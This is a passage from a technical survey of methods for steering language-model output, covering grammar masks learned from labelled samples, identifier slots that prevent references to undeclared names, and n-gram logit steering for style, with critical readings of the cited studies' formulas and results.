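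Take aabbcc. The innermost run of a's is empty and has size 0, the run around it has size 1, and the full run has size 2. The b's and c's also reach size 2. The first constraint on the top rule rejects a string if its first part has some size X and its second part does not have that size. Here X is 2 and the second part has size 2, so the constraint doesn't apply. The second constraint compares the first part with the third in the same way, and the grammar accepts the string. In aabc, the sizes are 2, 1 and 1. The first part has size 2 and the second part doesn't, so the grammar rejects it. (Strictly, this grammar also accepts the empty string, in which all three sizes are 0.)

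Learning works in the opposite direction. Suppose the counters already exist and the hypothesis space contains only three constraints, each requiring two of the counts to be equal.

| String | Label | Sizes | a = b | a = c | b = c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aabbcc | valid | 2, 2, 2 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| aabc | invalid | 2, 1, 1 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| aabbc | invalid | 2, 2, 1 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
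| aabcc | invalid | 2, 1, 2 | rejects | accepts | rejects |

Given only the valid string aabbcc and the invalid string aabc, a learner biased toward short rules would stop after one constraint, such as requiring equal numbers of a's and b's. That constraint fits both examples but wrongly accepts aabbc. If aabbc and aabcc are also labelled invalid, no single equality between two letter counts rejects all three invalid strings. Any two such equalities do, and together they make all three counts equal. The learner therefore needs invalid examples that break the pattern in different ways.

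### Learning from a model's own mistakes

Albinhassan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Enforcing Context-Sensitive Control for LLMs*, obtained such examples from a language model. They first used the grammar without annotations as a mask while the model wrote strings. Every string therefore had its letters in the right order, and the invalid ones were wrong only in their letter counts.

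To get a variety of mistakes, Albinhassan and colleagues varied the temperature, a number that divides every logit before softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. At 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding. They drew ten strings at each of eleven temperatures, from 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 110 strings per prompt. Their oracle, a short Python program, checked the order and number of the letters and labelled each string valid or invalid.

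After removing duplicates, they gave the plain grammar and the labelled strings to a learner based on ILASP. It searched for the smallest set of annotations that made the grammar accept every valid string and reject every invalid one. ILASP is guaranteed to find a solution if the hypothesis space contains one. In the last stage, the learned grammar served as a mask on the model's output, and the system no longer consulted the oracle.

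The study had two tasks. One required equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, and the other required equal numbers of a's and b's followed by any number of c's. The table gives the percentage of strings that were valid and is ordered by the score on the first task.

| Model | Equal a's, b's and c's | Equal a's and b's, any number of c's |
|---|---|---|
| Each Llama model with the learned grammar | 100.0 | 100.0 |
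| o4-mini | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| Llama 70B | 76.7 | 53.3 |
| o3-mini | 63.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama 8B | 46.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3B | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| Llama 1B | 20.0 | 6.7 |

A hand-written answer set grammar also gave 100%, and Albinhassan and colleagues found that it was identical to the learned one. The unmasked Llama models had considerable help. Their prompts stated the rule in words and gave examples, and the researchers drew 50 strings for each prompt and used the oracle to select one.

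The unmasked scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would miscount. They are also coarse. Every score is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 prompts per task, so o4-mini probably made three mistakes on one task and two on the other. Llama 8B scored 46.7% on the first task but 10.0% on the second, even though any string that is valid in the first is also valid in the second. The wording of the prompts may have mattered as much as the difficulty of the rule.

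The second task doesn't need a context-sensitive rule, because a context-free grammar can produce the matched a's and b's with S → aSb and S → ab, and then add c's with a separate rule. Only the equal-counts task requires more than a context-free grammar, so the evidence that the method learns context-sensitive rules comes from a single artificial language.

The score of 100% is also less surprising than it looks, because the mask makes invalid strings impossible once the learned grammar is correct. The main finding is that the samples were varied enough for ILASP to recover the right grammar. The researchers measured only validity, so a model that always wrote abc would have scored 100%, even though the equal-counts prompt asked for the longest string within a given limit.

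The SEM-CTRL experiments, which used hand-written answer set grammars, show how large the gap can be between valid and useful answers. One task was Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging coloured blocks into a target order. The grammar enforced rules such as not picking up a block while holding another. On 50 of these puzzles, masking made every plan valid, but only 6% of the plans from Llama 1B and 40% of those from Llama 70B reached the target, compared with 0% and 30% without the mask. A plan that picks up a block and puts it back down obeys all the rules but makes no progress. When Albinhassan and colleagues added a search procedure that tried many valid plans and scored how close each came to the target, the success rates rose to 76% and 98%.

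### What learning adds to an oracle

One objection to the learning study is that ILASP merely recovered a rule the researchers already knew, since they had written it into the Python oracle and the prompt.

But the oracle can judge only finished strings. If the model has written "aa", the program has to decide which letters may come next. The oracle would label both "aab" and "aac" invalid, although "aab" can still become aabbcc and "aac" can't become anything valid. A mask has to tell the two apart. In the notation of the study, where y is the text so far and L the set of valid strings, the tokens it allows are

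C(y) = {t : some string w in L begins with y followed by t}.

*ChopChop* treats checking this condition as a realizability problem. Most languages have too many possible endings to try each one on the oracle.

An answer set grammar makes the question manageable because its rules describe how a string is built. The decoder keeps all the partial parse trees that fit the text so far. For each possible next token, a solver tests whether at least one of those trees can take the token without breaking a constraint. After "aa", the model may write "a" or "b". After "aab", it can only write "b", and after "aabb", only "c". After "aabbcc", it has to stop. This test can be slow. For the grammars in the SEM-CTRL experiments, the worst-case time for checking constraints grows exponentially, although storing partial trees avoids some repeated work.

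The objection is still partly right, because for equal counts a programmer could write the check on unfinished text in a few lines, without any learning. The method would be more useful with an oracle whose rules nobody can read, such as a vendor's service that only accepts or rejects whole queries. The method could turn the service's results into a readable rule, and would then no longer need the service during generation. The study didn't test an oracle of this kind.

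Albinhassan and colleagues acknowledge three limits. Sampling may miss some relevant kinds of mistake, especially when there are many constraints. The method handles only hard rules, whereas translation and question answering often have better and worse answers. It also relies on the model to produce useful examples, and the model may not do so if its training data contained little similar text.

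The hypothesis space is another limitation. A person has to specify that candidate rules may mention sizes and add one to them, and the study describes the space only in general terms. Rader and Russo report the same problem across the field. Systems depend on hand-written background knowledge and need tight restrictions on the search. Many also run out of time on larger problems.

### Learning where names belong

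For names in code, the learner doesn't have to discover the relation between the distant parts, because it is always that a name must be among those available at that point. Languages differ in where names occur and which kinds of name fit there. Zhang and colleagues built a system around this simpler problem. One program, TemplateInductor, learns grammar fragments in advance, and another, GPROJ, fills in the available names while the model writes.

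They use the term "ghost reference" for a name that doesn't exist in its setting. It may be an undeclared variable, a missing database column or a command option that the installed version doesn't support. Models often produce one by following the conventions of a related language. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 236 billion parameters, kept writing "T.Buffer" in TileLang, a language for routines that run on graphics processors. The correct name in TileLang is "T.Tensor", and "T.Buffer" belongs to a neighbouring language.

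TemplateInductor starts with a few similar programs and compares them by anti-unification, which finds the most specific pattern that covers all of them. It keeps whatever the examples share and replaces the differences with placeholders. Two commands for FFmpeg, an audio and video tool, might contain these parts:

- amix=inputs=2:duration=first
- amix=inputs=3:duration=longest

Their most specific common pattern is amix=inputs=□:duration=□. A single placeholder would also cover both commands, but it would contain no information about them.

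A strong language model then decides what each placeholder means and whether several represent the same thing. In this example, the first placeholder can become a whole number, and the second can become one of the values the tool allows ("longest", "shortest" or "first"). If a placeholder's position always holds a previously declared name in the examples, the placeholder becomes a slot with a query attached, such as "all declared buffers in shared memory". The system also learns to record new names wherever the text declares them.

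Each fragment must then pass a validation gate. The system automatically generates counterexamples, for instance by substituting undeclared names, and a fragment passes only if it accepts the corpus examples and rejects the counterexamples. If it fails, the language model receives the offending case and tries again. The gate runs the same kind of grammar object that will later produce the mask, so it tests the rule in the form that will be used. Because each fragment covers only a small region of a program, TemplateInductor avoids the much harder problem of learning a whole language's grammar.

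For each position that holds a name, it produces four versions of increasing strictness. The first accepts any identifier, the second accepts any declared name, the third accepts only declared names of a suitable kind, and the fourth accepts only one specific name.

The system can learn these fragments from very small corpora. For database columns, 25 queries were enough to learn a fragment equivalent to a hand-written one. In three versions of a TileLang program, the system correctly grouped three differently named block sizes into one family of parameters. It also learned a fragment family that covers 69 related operators in a Huawei library, but Zhang and colleagues had no compiler for that library, so they could test the fragments only with a parser.

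### Filling the slots during generation

The learned fragment for matrix multiplication in TileLang is, in simplified form,

"T.gemm(" operand ", " operand ", " accumulator ")".

Suppose the model has already declared A_shared, B_shared and C_local. GPROJ stores each name and its kind in a table, Γ. When the model reaches the first operand, GPROJ looks up the declared shared-memory buffers and replaces the slot with a choice between A_shared and B_shared. It does the same for the second operand, and for the accumulator it finds only C_local. A masking engine turns the completed fragment into a mask. If the program later declares another suitable buffer, the next call can use it too.

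In one recorded run with an open identifier in the operand position, the mask allowed 32,451 tokens to start the name, and the model wrote a buffer name that didn't exist. Using the slot instead limited the model to declared buffers.

If there are no suitable names yet, GPROJ can fall back to the looser fragment and let the model write any identifier. Generation then continues, but without the guarantee at that position. An empty slot can also be a sign that the program is missing a declaration, and GPROJ can detect this before the model writes the name.

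### The no-ghost theorem

The guarantee follows from three conditions on a fragment G. Every position for a name must be a slot, every slot must have at least one candidate, and every candidate must be in Γ. Write G[Γ] for the fragment with its slots filled in, L(G[Γ]) for the strings it accepts, refs(w) for the names that a string w refers to, and dom(Γ) for the declared names. The theorem states that

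L(G[Γ]) ⊆ {w : refs(w) ⊆ dom(Γ)}.

Under this mask, the model can't write a string that refers to an undeclared name, because any name in the string comes from a slot, and each slot allows only its candidates, which are all declared names.

Inserting the candidates into the grammar is the one delicate step, because a vertical bar normally divides an entire rule. Without parentheses around the list, the rule `"T.gemm(" "A" | "B" ")"` would match either `T.gemm(A` or `B)`, neither of which is a complete call. GPROJ therefore puts parentheses around the candidates and escapes any special characters in the names.

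The theorem assumes that the masking engine interprets the grammar exactly as the proof does. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 24 combinations of names and grammar constructs, including names that contained quotation marks and vertical bars. The engine accepted all 90 valid strings and rejected all 772 invalid ones. This is good evidence for the assumption, but the theorem still depends on it. For whole programs, GPROJ must also record declarations correctly and track where each name is visible, because an error in the table would make the mask wrong.

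Even then, the guarantee covers only names. The model may pick the wrong buffer from the list, and it may reach its token limit before finishing the program.

### Why ready-made grammars are not enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that if names can be arbitrarily long, switching between a finite collection of grammars prepared in advance cannot replace building grammars during generation. Suppose the text so far has declared the set of names D, and the chosen grammar allows the set S at the next position. S must contain nothing outside D, or the grammar would allow undeclared names. S must also contain everything in D, or the grammar would block legitimate names. S must therefore equal D. But programs can declare infinitely many different sets of names, while a finite collection offers only finitely many choices of S. At least two different sets of declared names would therefore share the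 same S, and S would be wrong for at least one of them.

With only n possible names, a developer could prepare one grammar for each set of declarations, but that would take 2^n grammars, or more than a million for twenty names. Synchromesh and some other earlier systems also work out the permitted names from the text so far, so the proof doesn't establish GPROJ as the only solution. Zhang and colleagues' contribution is to learn the fragments from examples and choose how strict each one should be.

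### Results on TileLang, P4 and SQL

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues varied only whether the position for the name was a slot or an open identifier, keeping the prompt, model and surrounding fragment the same. On a TileLang matrix-multiplication task, Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, produced code that compiled in 75% of 12 attempts with slots and in none with open identifiers. The rates were 83% and 0% for a model with 20 billion parameters, and 67% and 0% for one with 27 billion. With only 12 attempts each, the differences between models mean little. Ghost references caused all the failures with open identifiers but none of those with slots.

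DeepSeek-V4-Flash also failed when it wrote TileLang without constraints, because all eight of its first programs used forms that TileLang doesn't support. Under the learned grammars, it wrote 20 programs with no ghost references, 12 for matrix multiplication and 8 for simpler tasks. Of these, 19 gave numerically correct results, and the other compiled but needed too much memory. For a small model, valid names are a weaker sign that a program is correct. When Qwen3-0.6B used slots to write a more complicated routine, all eight of its programs compiled, but only five gave the right numbers.

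The pattern was the same in P4, a language for controlling how network devices process data. All eight programs with open identifiers contained ghosts and failed to compile, while all the programs with slots compiled. For a Git command that switches between branches, the open version produced a nonexistent branch name all eight times, and the slot version always produced an existing one.

Zhang and colleagues report two very different baselines for SQL, the language of database queries. Both come from Qwen3-0.6B answering questions from Spider, a standard collection of databases and questions. In one test, the model wrote whole queries without constraints, making three attempts at each of 30 hard questions. Of these queries, 87% ran and 76% returned the same result as the reference query. The share of correct results rose to 100% when slots were limited to the columns of the relevant table.

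In the other test, a mask made the query follow a grammar but allowed any identifier as the column name. All 90 queries named a column that didn't exist, and none returned the right result. The model doesn't normally do this, as the 76% shows. Having to fill an open slot in a fixed pattern apparently led it to names it would rarely have used without the mask. The test isolates the effect of the slot but greatly exaggerates how often an ordinary user would meet the problem.

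The improvement from 76% to 100% is closer to what a user would gain, though the slot may not account for all of it. The SQL fragment that Zhang and colleagues print as an example already contains "FROM singer", so the model no longer has to choose the table. A comparison of several methods on 60 queries suggests the same.

| Method | Correct results | Ghost columns | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
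| Open identifier under a mask | 0.0% | 60 | 20.8 |
| No constraints | 70.0% | 11 | 22.9 |
| Prompt listing the table's columns | 93.3% | 4 | 17.2 |
| Up to four tries after errors | 90.0% | 5 | 40.0 |
| Slots with the table's columns | 100% | 0 | 6.6 |

Without constraints, 18 queries gave the wrong result but only 11 ghost columns appeared, so some of the errors were of other kinds, and the mask prevented those too. The low token count suggests that the fragment supplied much of the query. Just listing the columns in the prompt closed most of the gap, leaving four wrong results out of 60. For a stronger model on a familiar language such as SQL, a good prompt might be enough.

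Prompts and retries are less dependable when mistakes go unnoticed. In CMake, a tool for building software, a misspelled variable silently becomes an empty string. Zhang and colleagues found that 8 of 11 kinds of CMake error produced no message, so a system that retries after an error message would not retry in those cases. A mask can exclude the misspelled variable before the model writes it.

The slots slow the model somewhat because GPROJ has to build new grammars during generation. Compared with XGrammar, a widely used engine for ordinary grammar masks, GPROJ produced between 10.6% and 17.8% fewer tokens per second, and 14.0% fewer on average. Compared with unconstrained generation, the average loss was 17.3%, ranging from about 11% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to nearly 30% for Qwen3-0.6B in the worst case. Generation can still finish sooner when the output with slots needs fewer tokens. At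 the speeds measured for Qwen3-0.6B on single SQL queries, 22.9 unconstrained tokens would take about 0.26 seconds, and 6.6 tokens with slots would take about 0.09 seconds.

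## Using word-sequence statistics from a corpus to steer style

Style has no sharp boundary like the one between declared and undeclared names in a program. No single word makes a sentence sound like *Don Quixote* or a Polish tender notice, so a hard rule would usually be too crude. A corpus can still show a style's tendencies, and the simplest way to record them is to count how often each token follows another.

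An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. An n-gram table lists how often each possible next token followed each context of n − 1 tokens. Dividing each count by the context's total gives a probability, and each entry can then serve as a soft rule about what to write next. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives examples from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. "Want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so the probability of "to" after "want" is 608/927, or about 0.66. "Food" follows "chinese" in 82 of 158 cases, or about 0.52.

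The main difficulty is that many word sequences never occur in the corpus. In the same example, Jurafsky and Martin chose eight words that go well together, yet half of the 64 possible pairs are missing. Even more of the possible longer sequences are missing. Some are missing only because the corpus is small, but a steering method has to handle them all.

### Adding corpus probabilities to the logits

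To steer a model with such a table, a program can add the logarithm of the corpus probability to each token's logit:

z′_i = z_i + λ log P(i | context).

The number λ sets how strongly the corpus statistics affect the output. After softmax, the addition multiplies a token's weight by P^λ. Suppose that in the café's old listings, "cheap" follows "serves" 10% of the time, "affordable" 60% and "simple" 30%, while the model gives these words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At λ = 0.5, the combined probabilities are about 0.40, 0.49 and 0.11, so "affordable" becomes more likely than "cheap". At λ = 1, they are about 0.22, 0.67 and 0.11.

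Speech recognition uses the same sum, called shallow fusion. *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes how a recogniser takes its own score for a transcript and adds the weighted log-probability from a language model trained on text from the target domain.

### Perplexity

Most studies of this kind measure success with perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, it is

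exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log P(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))).

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity under an n-gram table built from an author's work roughly measures how well a text matches the author's style, and perplexity under the original language model roughly measures fluency. Lower is better in both cases, but repetitive text also has low perplexity because it is very easy to predict.

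### Ahmed's experiment

Ahmed tested n-gram steering on TinyLlama-1.1B, using tables of one-, two- and three-token sequences built from each of three corpora: an English translation of *Don Quixote*, 200,000 news headlines and 200,000 research abstracts. The model continued twenty opening lines, five each in narrative, dialogue, expository and technical styles, at fourteen steering strengths from 0 to 1. Each output was 256 tokens long, and the main runs used greedy decoding.

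For comparison, Ahmed prompted the model to write in the style of Cervantes, and fine-tuned it on headlines with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The values marked "about" are calculated from the percentage improvements Ahmed reports.

| Corpus and method | Style perplexity | Base-model perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| *Don Quixote*, no steering | 4,751 | 43.4 |
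| *Don Quixote*, steering at 0.1 | 3,578 | 21.1 |
| *Don Quixote*, prompt | about 1,107 | 7.6 |
| Headlines, no steering | 1,698 | 43.4 |
| Headlines, LoRA | about 114 | about 1.4 |
| Abstracts, no steering | 5,632 | 43.4 |
| Abstracts, steering at 1.0 | over 110,000 | over 6,000 |

Steering improved style perplexity in only one setting, by 24.7% on *Don Quixote* at strength 0.1. Prompting improved it by 76.7% on the same corpus. For headlines and abstracts, every strength above zero made the style score worse. Ahmed concludes that the method is fragile and that prompting and LoRA outperform it, although the study never compares prompting and LoRA on the same corpus.

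Even the one success is doubtful, because a few texts can dominate these averages. The unsteered continuation of "I still remember the moment when everything began to change" has a base-model perplexity of 1.9, but the average over all twenty prompts is 43.4. If nineteen texts scored about 2, the twentieth would have to score about 830. The fall to 21.1 could therefore come from a change in a single text. For the abstracts, the standard deviation of the twenty unsteered style scores was 3.09 times their mean, so one or two texts account for most of the total. Switching from greedy decoding to random sampling raised the unsteered average from about 5,600 to 42,400, a far larger change than the 24.7% improvement.

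The samples also show that repetitive text can get a low perplexity. Among the steered continuations of "I still remember" that Ahmed prints for *Don Quixote*, the one at strength 0.4 has the best style perplexity, 393, and a base-model perplexity of 1.4. It repeats the feeling of rain on the narrator's skin until the text ends. LoRA's average of about 1.4 could also come from repetition, not just fluency.

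### The sign of the update

There is a more basic problem in the printed formula, which is

z′_i = z_i + λ Σ_n w_n log P_n(i | context),

with weights w of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for sequences of one, two and three tokens. Ahmed specifies that the program changes only the logits of tokens listed in the tables for the current context, at most 512 per table, and leaves all other logits alone. But the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative. The rule therefore subtracts something from every token that the corpus contains in that context, and nothing from the tokens it doesn't.

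The three-token table has a weight of 0.6. Used alone at full strength, it multiplies a listed token's odds against an unlisted token by 0.5^0.6, or about 0.66, if the listed token follows the context half the time in the corpus, and by about 0.06 if its corpus probability is 0.01. The table favours the listed tokens in the right order, because it penalises the most common ones least, but it makes all of them less likely relative to tokens that never follow the context in the corpus.

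In the café example, if the old listings never put "cheap" after "serves", but use "affordable" there 60% of the time and "simple" 40%, a single table of weight 1 at full strength leaves "cheap" at 0.6 and lowers "affordable" from 0.3 to 0.18 and "simple" from 0.1 to 0.04. Rescaling then raises the probability of "cheap" from 0.6 to 0.73.

Smoothing makes the problem worse for rare phrases. To avoid zeros, Ahmed adds 0.001 to every count. TinyLlama's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so this adds 32 to each context's total. If a two-token context occurs once in the book, the token that follows it gets a probability of 1.001/33, or about 0.03, instead of 1. The formula then multiplies that token's odds by about 0.12, so an author's unusual phrases receive some of the heaviest penalties.

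Ahmed doesn't mention the sign. The discussion describes the method as boosting tokens that fit the corpus, and explains that negative strengths were excluded because they would repel the model from the style. Under the printed rule, however, positive strengths repel it. Negative strengths wouldn't properly fix this, because they would reward listed tokens but give the rarest ones the largest rewards.

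The results look like what one would expect from a penalty. For headlines, the share of generated tokens that are among the corpus's 5,000 most common fell from 0.826 without steering to 0.454 at strength 0.9. For *Don Quixote*, the share of two-token sequences that occur in the book fell from 0.478 to 0.141. At strengths of 0.6 and above, the "I still remember" story turned into a screenplay set in a modern kitchen, with scene headings and names in capitals. Ahmed attributes the decline to repetitive loops and the short context of n-grams. Those may contribute, but the penalty alone would push the model away from the corpus's vocabulary.

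If the program followed the printed formula, the experiment shows that penalising a corpus's words doesn't produce its style, but it doesn't test a table that rewards them. The failure is harder to interpret if the program differed from the formula. The results for prompting and LoRA don't depend on the formula, but the same unstable averages affect them.

### Rules that reward the corpus's words

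A correct version has to give unlisted tokens a low corpus probability instead of leaving them out of the sum. In one comparison in *The COUNT*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) take the eight most likely continuations from a table and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, so that the unlisted tokens always share a total of at least 0.0001. They then multiply each of the model's probabilities by the corresponding corpus probability raised to the power 0.1, and rescale the results to sum to 1.

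*Transferring Extreme Subword Style Using Ngram Model-Based Logit Scaling* (Messner and Lippincott, 2025) uses a different formula, which correctly gives a larger boost to listed tokens that are more likely in the corpus. It adds −f/log P to a listed token's logit, where f is an adjustable weight. Because log P is negative, this term is positive, and it grows without limit as P approaches 1. The model is therefore almost forced to choose a continuation that is nearly certain in the corpus. The table shows how each method changes a listed token's odds against an unlisted one.

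| Rule | Corpus probability 0.5 | Corpus probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed, three-token table, full strength | × 0.66 | × 0.06 |
| Messner and Lippincott, f = 1 | × 4.2 | × 1.2 |
| Magnusson and colleagues, if listed tokens hold 90% of the corpus probability | × 3.7 | × 2.5 |

Messner and Lippincott wanted a model to write in the dialect spellings of nineteenth-century American fiction, such as "w'en" for "when". N-grams suit this task well because many of the dialect features are inside words and the right choice depends on only a few preceding tokens. They built n-gram tables from two sets of full texts and from the dialogue of three characters. At each step, the program looks for a match in the four-token table, then in the shorter ones, and changes nothing if it finds none. They had Mistral 7B continue fifty story prompts under sixteen combinations of weights.

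They judged the results by comparing the output's perplexity under GPT-2, an older model, with that of the original dialect text. Ordinary stories score about 41, and heavy dialect scores much higher because GPT-2 assigns low probability to the spellings. The aim is to match the original's perplexity, not to minimise it. The table gives the closest match from their three prompts and the closest from the weightings they count as best.

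| Source of the style | Corpus tokens | Original text | Prompting | N-gram steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julius, dialogue | 11,350 | 166.5 | 22.2 | 159.7 |
| Almira Todd, dialogue | 12,273 | 49.9 | 23.3 | 50.2 |
| Uncle Remus, dialogue | 48,217 | 128.7 | 41.9 | 108.0 |
| *Uncle Remus*, full text | 82,365 | 106.5 | 41.9 | 109.9 |
| Mr. Dooley stories | 366,037 | 110.0 | 30.7 | 117.3 |

The match in perplexity is close even with corpora of 11,000 or 12,000 tokens, but gibberish can also have high perplexity. In the sample for Julius, a Charles Chesnutt character, the model writes "wuz", "dis" and "w'en" in sensible places and produces plausible spellings that aren't in the corpus, such as "pussew" for "pursue". It also repeats "a man in dis settlement w'en he wuz" in a story about Leonardo DiCaprio, where the phrase makes little sense. The style clearly comes through, but the content suffers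 somewhat, and perplexity doesn't measure that.

Messner and Lippincott tried to guard against surprising nonsense by also scoring the original texts with a blend of GPT-2 and the n-gram tables. With all weights at zero, this score should equal the plain GPT-2 score, but the column labelled Julius starts at 49.87, which is Todd's score, and the other columns are out of place too. This may be only a printing mistake, but they used the score to pick the best weightings. The method also failed with greedy decoding, and with Llama 3.2 3B in place of Mistral, where the output mostly stayed well short of the target perplexity.

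A table can also record what sets a style apart instead of what is common in it. Much of an ordinary n-gram table reflects English in general, since "of the" is frequent in almost any corpus. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, score each token by how much more often it occurs in the target corpus than in contrasting ones, divided by the uncertainty of that estimate. At each step, the program takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores, which multiplies their odds against the other 50 by about 4.5. The score ignores the preceding words, but they still affect the choice because the model uses them to produce the 100 candidates.

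They tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B rewrite news articles at one of three reading levels. GPT-4o, as judge, identified the intended level in 84.5% of the steered texts and 37.1% of the prompted ones, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. The prompting baseline was weak because the model had not been trained to follow instructions. Three human readers, who saw only the steered texts, identified the level 78% of the time for elementary texts, 63% for intermediate and 73% for advanced. Accuracy again depended on the size of the bonus. It was 64.7% at a bonus of 1.0 and declined above 1.5.

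An and colleagues also checked whether the scores steered style in the right direction. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered reading-level accuracy by 28 to 46 percentage points. When the target was elementary, using the table for advanced texts lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 9.5%. The steering therefore depended on the statistics themselves, and a reversed table produced the opposite style.

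Magnusson and colleagues found that applying corpus counts to a finished model's output can adapt it to a new domain without training, but feeding the counts into the model as an extra input during its original training worked better overall. They tested a model of about a billion parameters trained with this extra input, giving a quarter of the weight to a table built from mathematical, biomedical or legal text. This improved the model's predictions of the reference answers in all three domains, but its average accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose only for mathematics and law.

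Prompting also falls short on style. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested four prompting set-ups for Qwen 3 32B on posts by fifty bloggers. The prompts ranged from a bare content summary to writing samples with explicit notes on style. On a measure of authorship similarity, all four set-ups scored below the floor set by comparing different human authors.

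### SymbSteer: one table in the prompt and the decoder

Formal documents repeat phrases far more than fiction does, which should make a small table of word sequences more useful. In *Hybrid Symbolic-Neural Domain Adaptation via SymbSteer*, Gontar and Gontar (2025) extracted 23,188 distinct three-word sequences from 52,867 tokens of Polish public procurement documents about university construction projects.

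Before generation, SymbSteer samples word sequences from the table and puts them into the prompt as examples. During generation, it raises the model's probability for each token to the power λ and the table's probability to the power 1 − λ, then multiplies the two. Gontar and Gontar used DistilGPT2, which has only 82 million parameters, and ran it on an ordinary processor. They compared the output with reference texts by BLEU score (here on a scale from 0 to 1), longest shared subsequence (ROUGE-L) and similarity in meaning as measured with another neural network (BERTScore).

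| Set-up | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked prompt | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Prompt sampled from the table | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Table used in decoding only | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

Using the table in both places gave the best scores, with a combined gain roughly equal to the sum of the two separate gains. But Gontar and Gontar built the table from all 52,867 tokens and don't describe a separate test set. If the reference texts came from the same documents, a table that encourages copying would raise all three scores without making the system better at writing new notices. They also don't report the number of test texts or the value of λ.

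Gontar and Gontar's formula treats missing entries in the opposite way from Ahmed's. It has no smoothing, so a sequence that never occurs in the corpus has probability zero, and multiplying by zero removes the token. Taken literally, this soft rule is a hard mask that allows only three-word sequences found in the corpus, and it is undefined when the last two words never occur together there. Elsewhere they describe unlikely tokens as penalised, not forbidden, so their program may have been less strict than the formula.

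### Local RetoMaton: an automaton built from task text

An n-gram table finds a match only when the preceding words are identical. In *Rethinking Reasoning in LLMs*, Mamidala, Chhabra and Mali (2025) match contexts by similarity instead. Their system, Local RetoMaton, runs task text through the language model. At each position, it stores the token that came next and the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the context. A clustering algorithm groups similar hidden states, and each group becomes a state of a weighted finite automaton. Links between the stored entries record which context followed which in the text.

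During generation, the system finds stored contexts close to the current one, and each of them votes for the token that followed it, with closer contexts counting more. The program mixes the votes with the model's own prediction:

P = λ P_stored + (1 − λ) P_model.

After the model produces a token, the system follows the links from the entries that predicted it, and searches the whole store again if none remain. Mamidala and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.25. The formula adds probabilities instead of multiplying them, so at these values a token with no stored support keeps at least three quarters of its original probability. Gaps in the corpus therefore cause little harm.

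The experiments covered question answering and mathematics, not style. With Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 42.0% on trivia questions (counting only exact matches), from 48.8% to 50.5% on school mathematics problems, and from 23.0% to 30.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A store built from general Wikipedia articles brought no improvement, so the gains depended on the choice of corpus.

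These gains are less impressive than they look. Mamidala and colleagues tried up to sixty combinations of settings for each task and reported the best. The improvement in mathematics is about 23 of 1,319 problems, which choosing the best settings might explain on its own. MMLU has four options per question, so the starting score of 23% was below chance, and some of the improvement may come from the model learning to format an answer. For trivia, the system built a separate store for each question from documents gathered as evidence for that question, which gave the model information it otherwise lacked.

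### Reading a table with thousands of entries

Each entry in an n-gram table is easy to read because it contains only a context, a next token and a count. Magnusson and colleagues point out that users can correct or extend their tables row by row, but their main table takes up 797 gigabytes. Even SymbSteer's 23,188 sequences would take about 32 hours to read at five seconds each, and the reader would still not know how the entries combine over a paragraph. An n-gram table also needs a separate entry for each wording, whereas a logic-based soft rule, such as those in the DECIDER system, can cover a whole class of words with one condition.

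Local RetoMaton is harder to read as a set of rules, because its states are clusters of hidden states with no description. It does log the passages retrieved for each prediction. When the version built from Wikipedia wrongly answered that stereo records first went on sale in the 40s, one logged passage mentioned "'30s and '40", which suggests where the mistake came from. In a wage calculation, though, the passage retrieved for the dollar sign was about buying things with a card. That explains why a dollar sign seemed likely, but doesn't help a reader check whether the sum was right.

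Checking a large table's effect is more practical than reading its entries. An operator can pick a few contexts, print the model's probabilities before and after steering, and see whether the words the corpus favours have become more likely. Checking a single context this way would have been enough to reveal the problem with Ahmed's printed formula.

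## Learning rules for rewriting sentences

Simplifying an encyclopedia article or paraphrasing a question means rewording a finished text while keeping its content. An n-gram table is little help because it doesn't show which wording can replace another. Pairs made up of a sentence and a reworded version of it do contain that information, and a program can look for the change that turns one into the other.

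### Extracting a rule from one pair

*Abstract Rule Learning for Paraphrase Generation* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2022) uses two questions about tornadoes to illustrate how a program can learn a rewriting rule. The program aligns the questions, keeps some words fixed and replaces the rest with a slot, here called Z, which any word or phrase can fill.

| | Source | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pair | what makes tornado happen | what could be the reason of tornado |
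| Fixed words | what makes … happen | what could be the reason of … |
| Slot | tornado | tornado |
| Rule | what makes Z happen | what could be the reason of Z |

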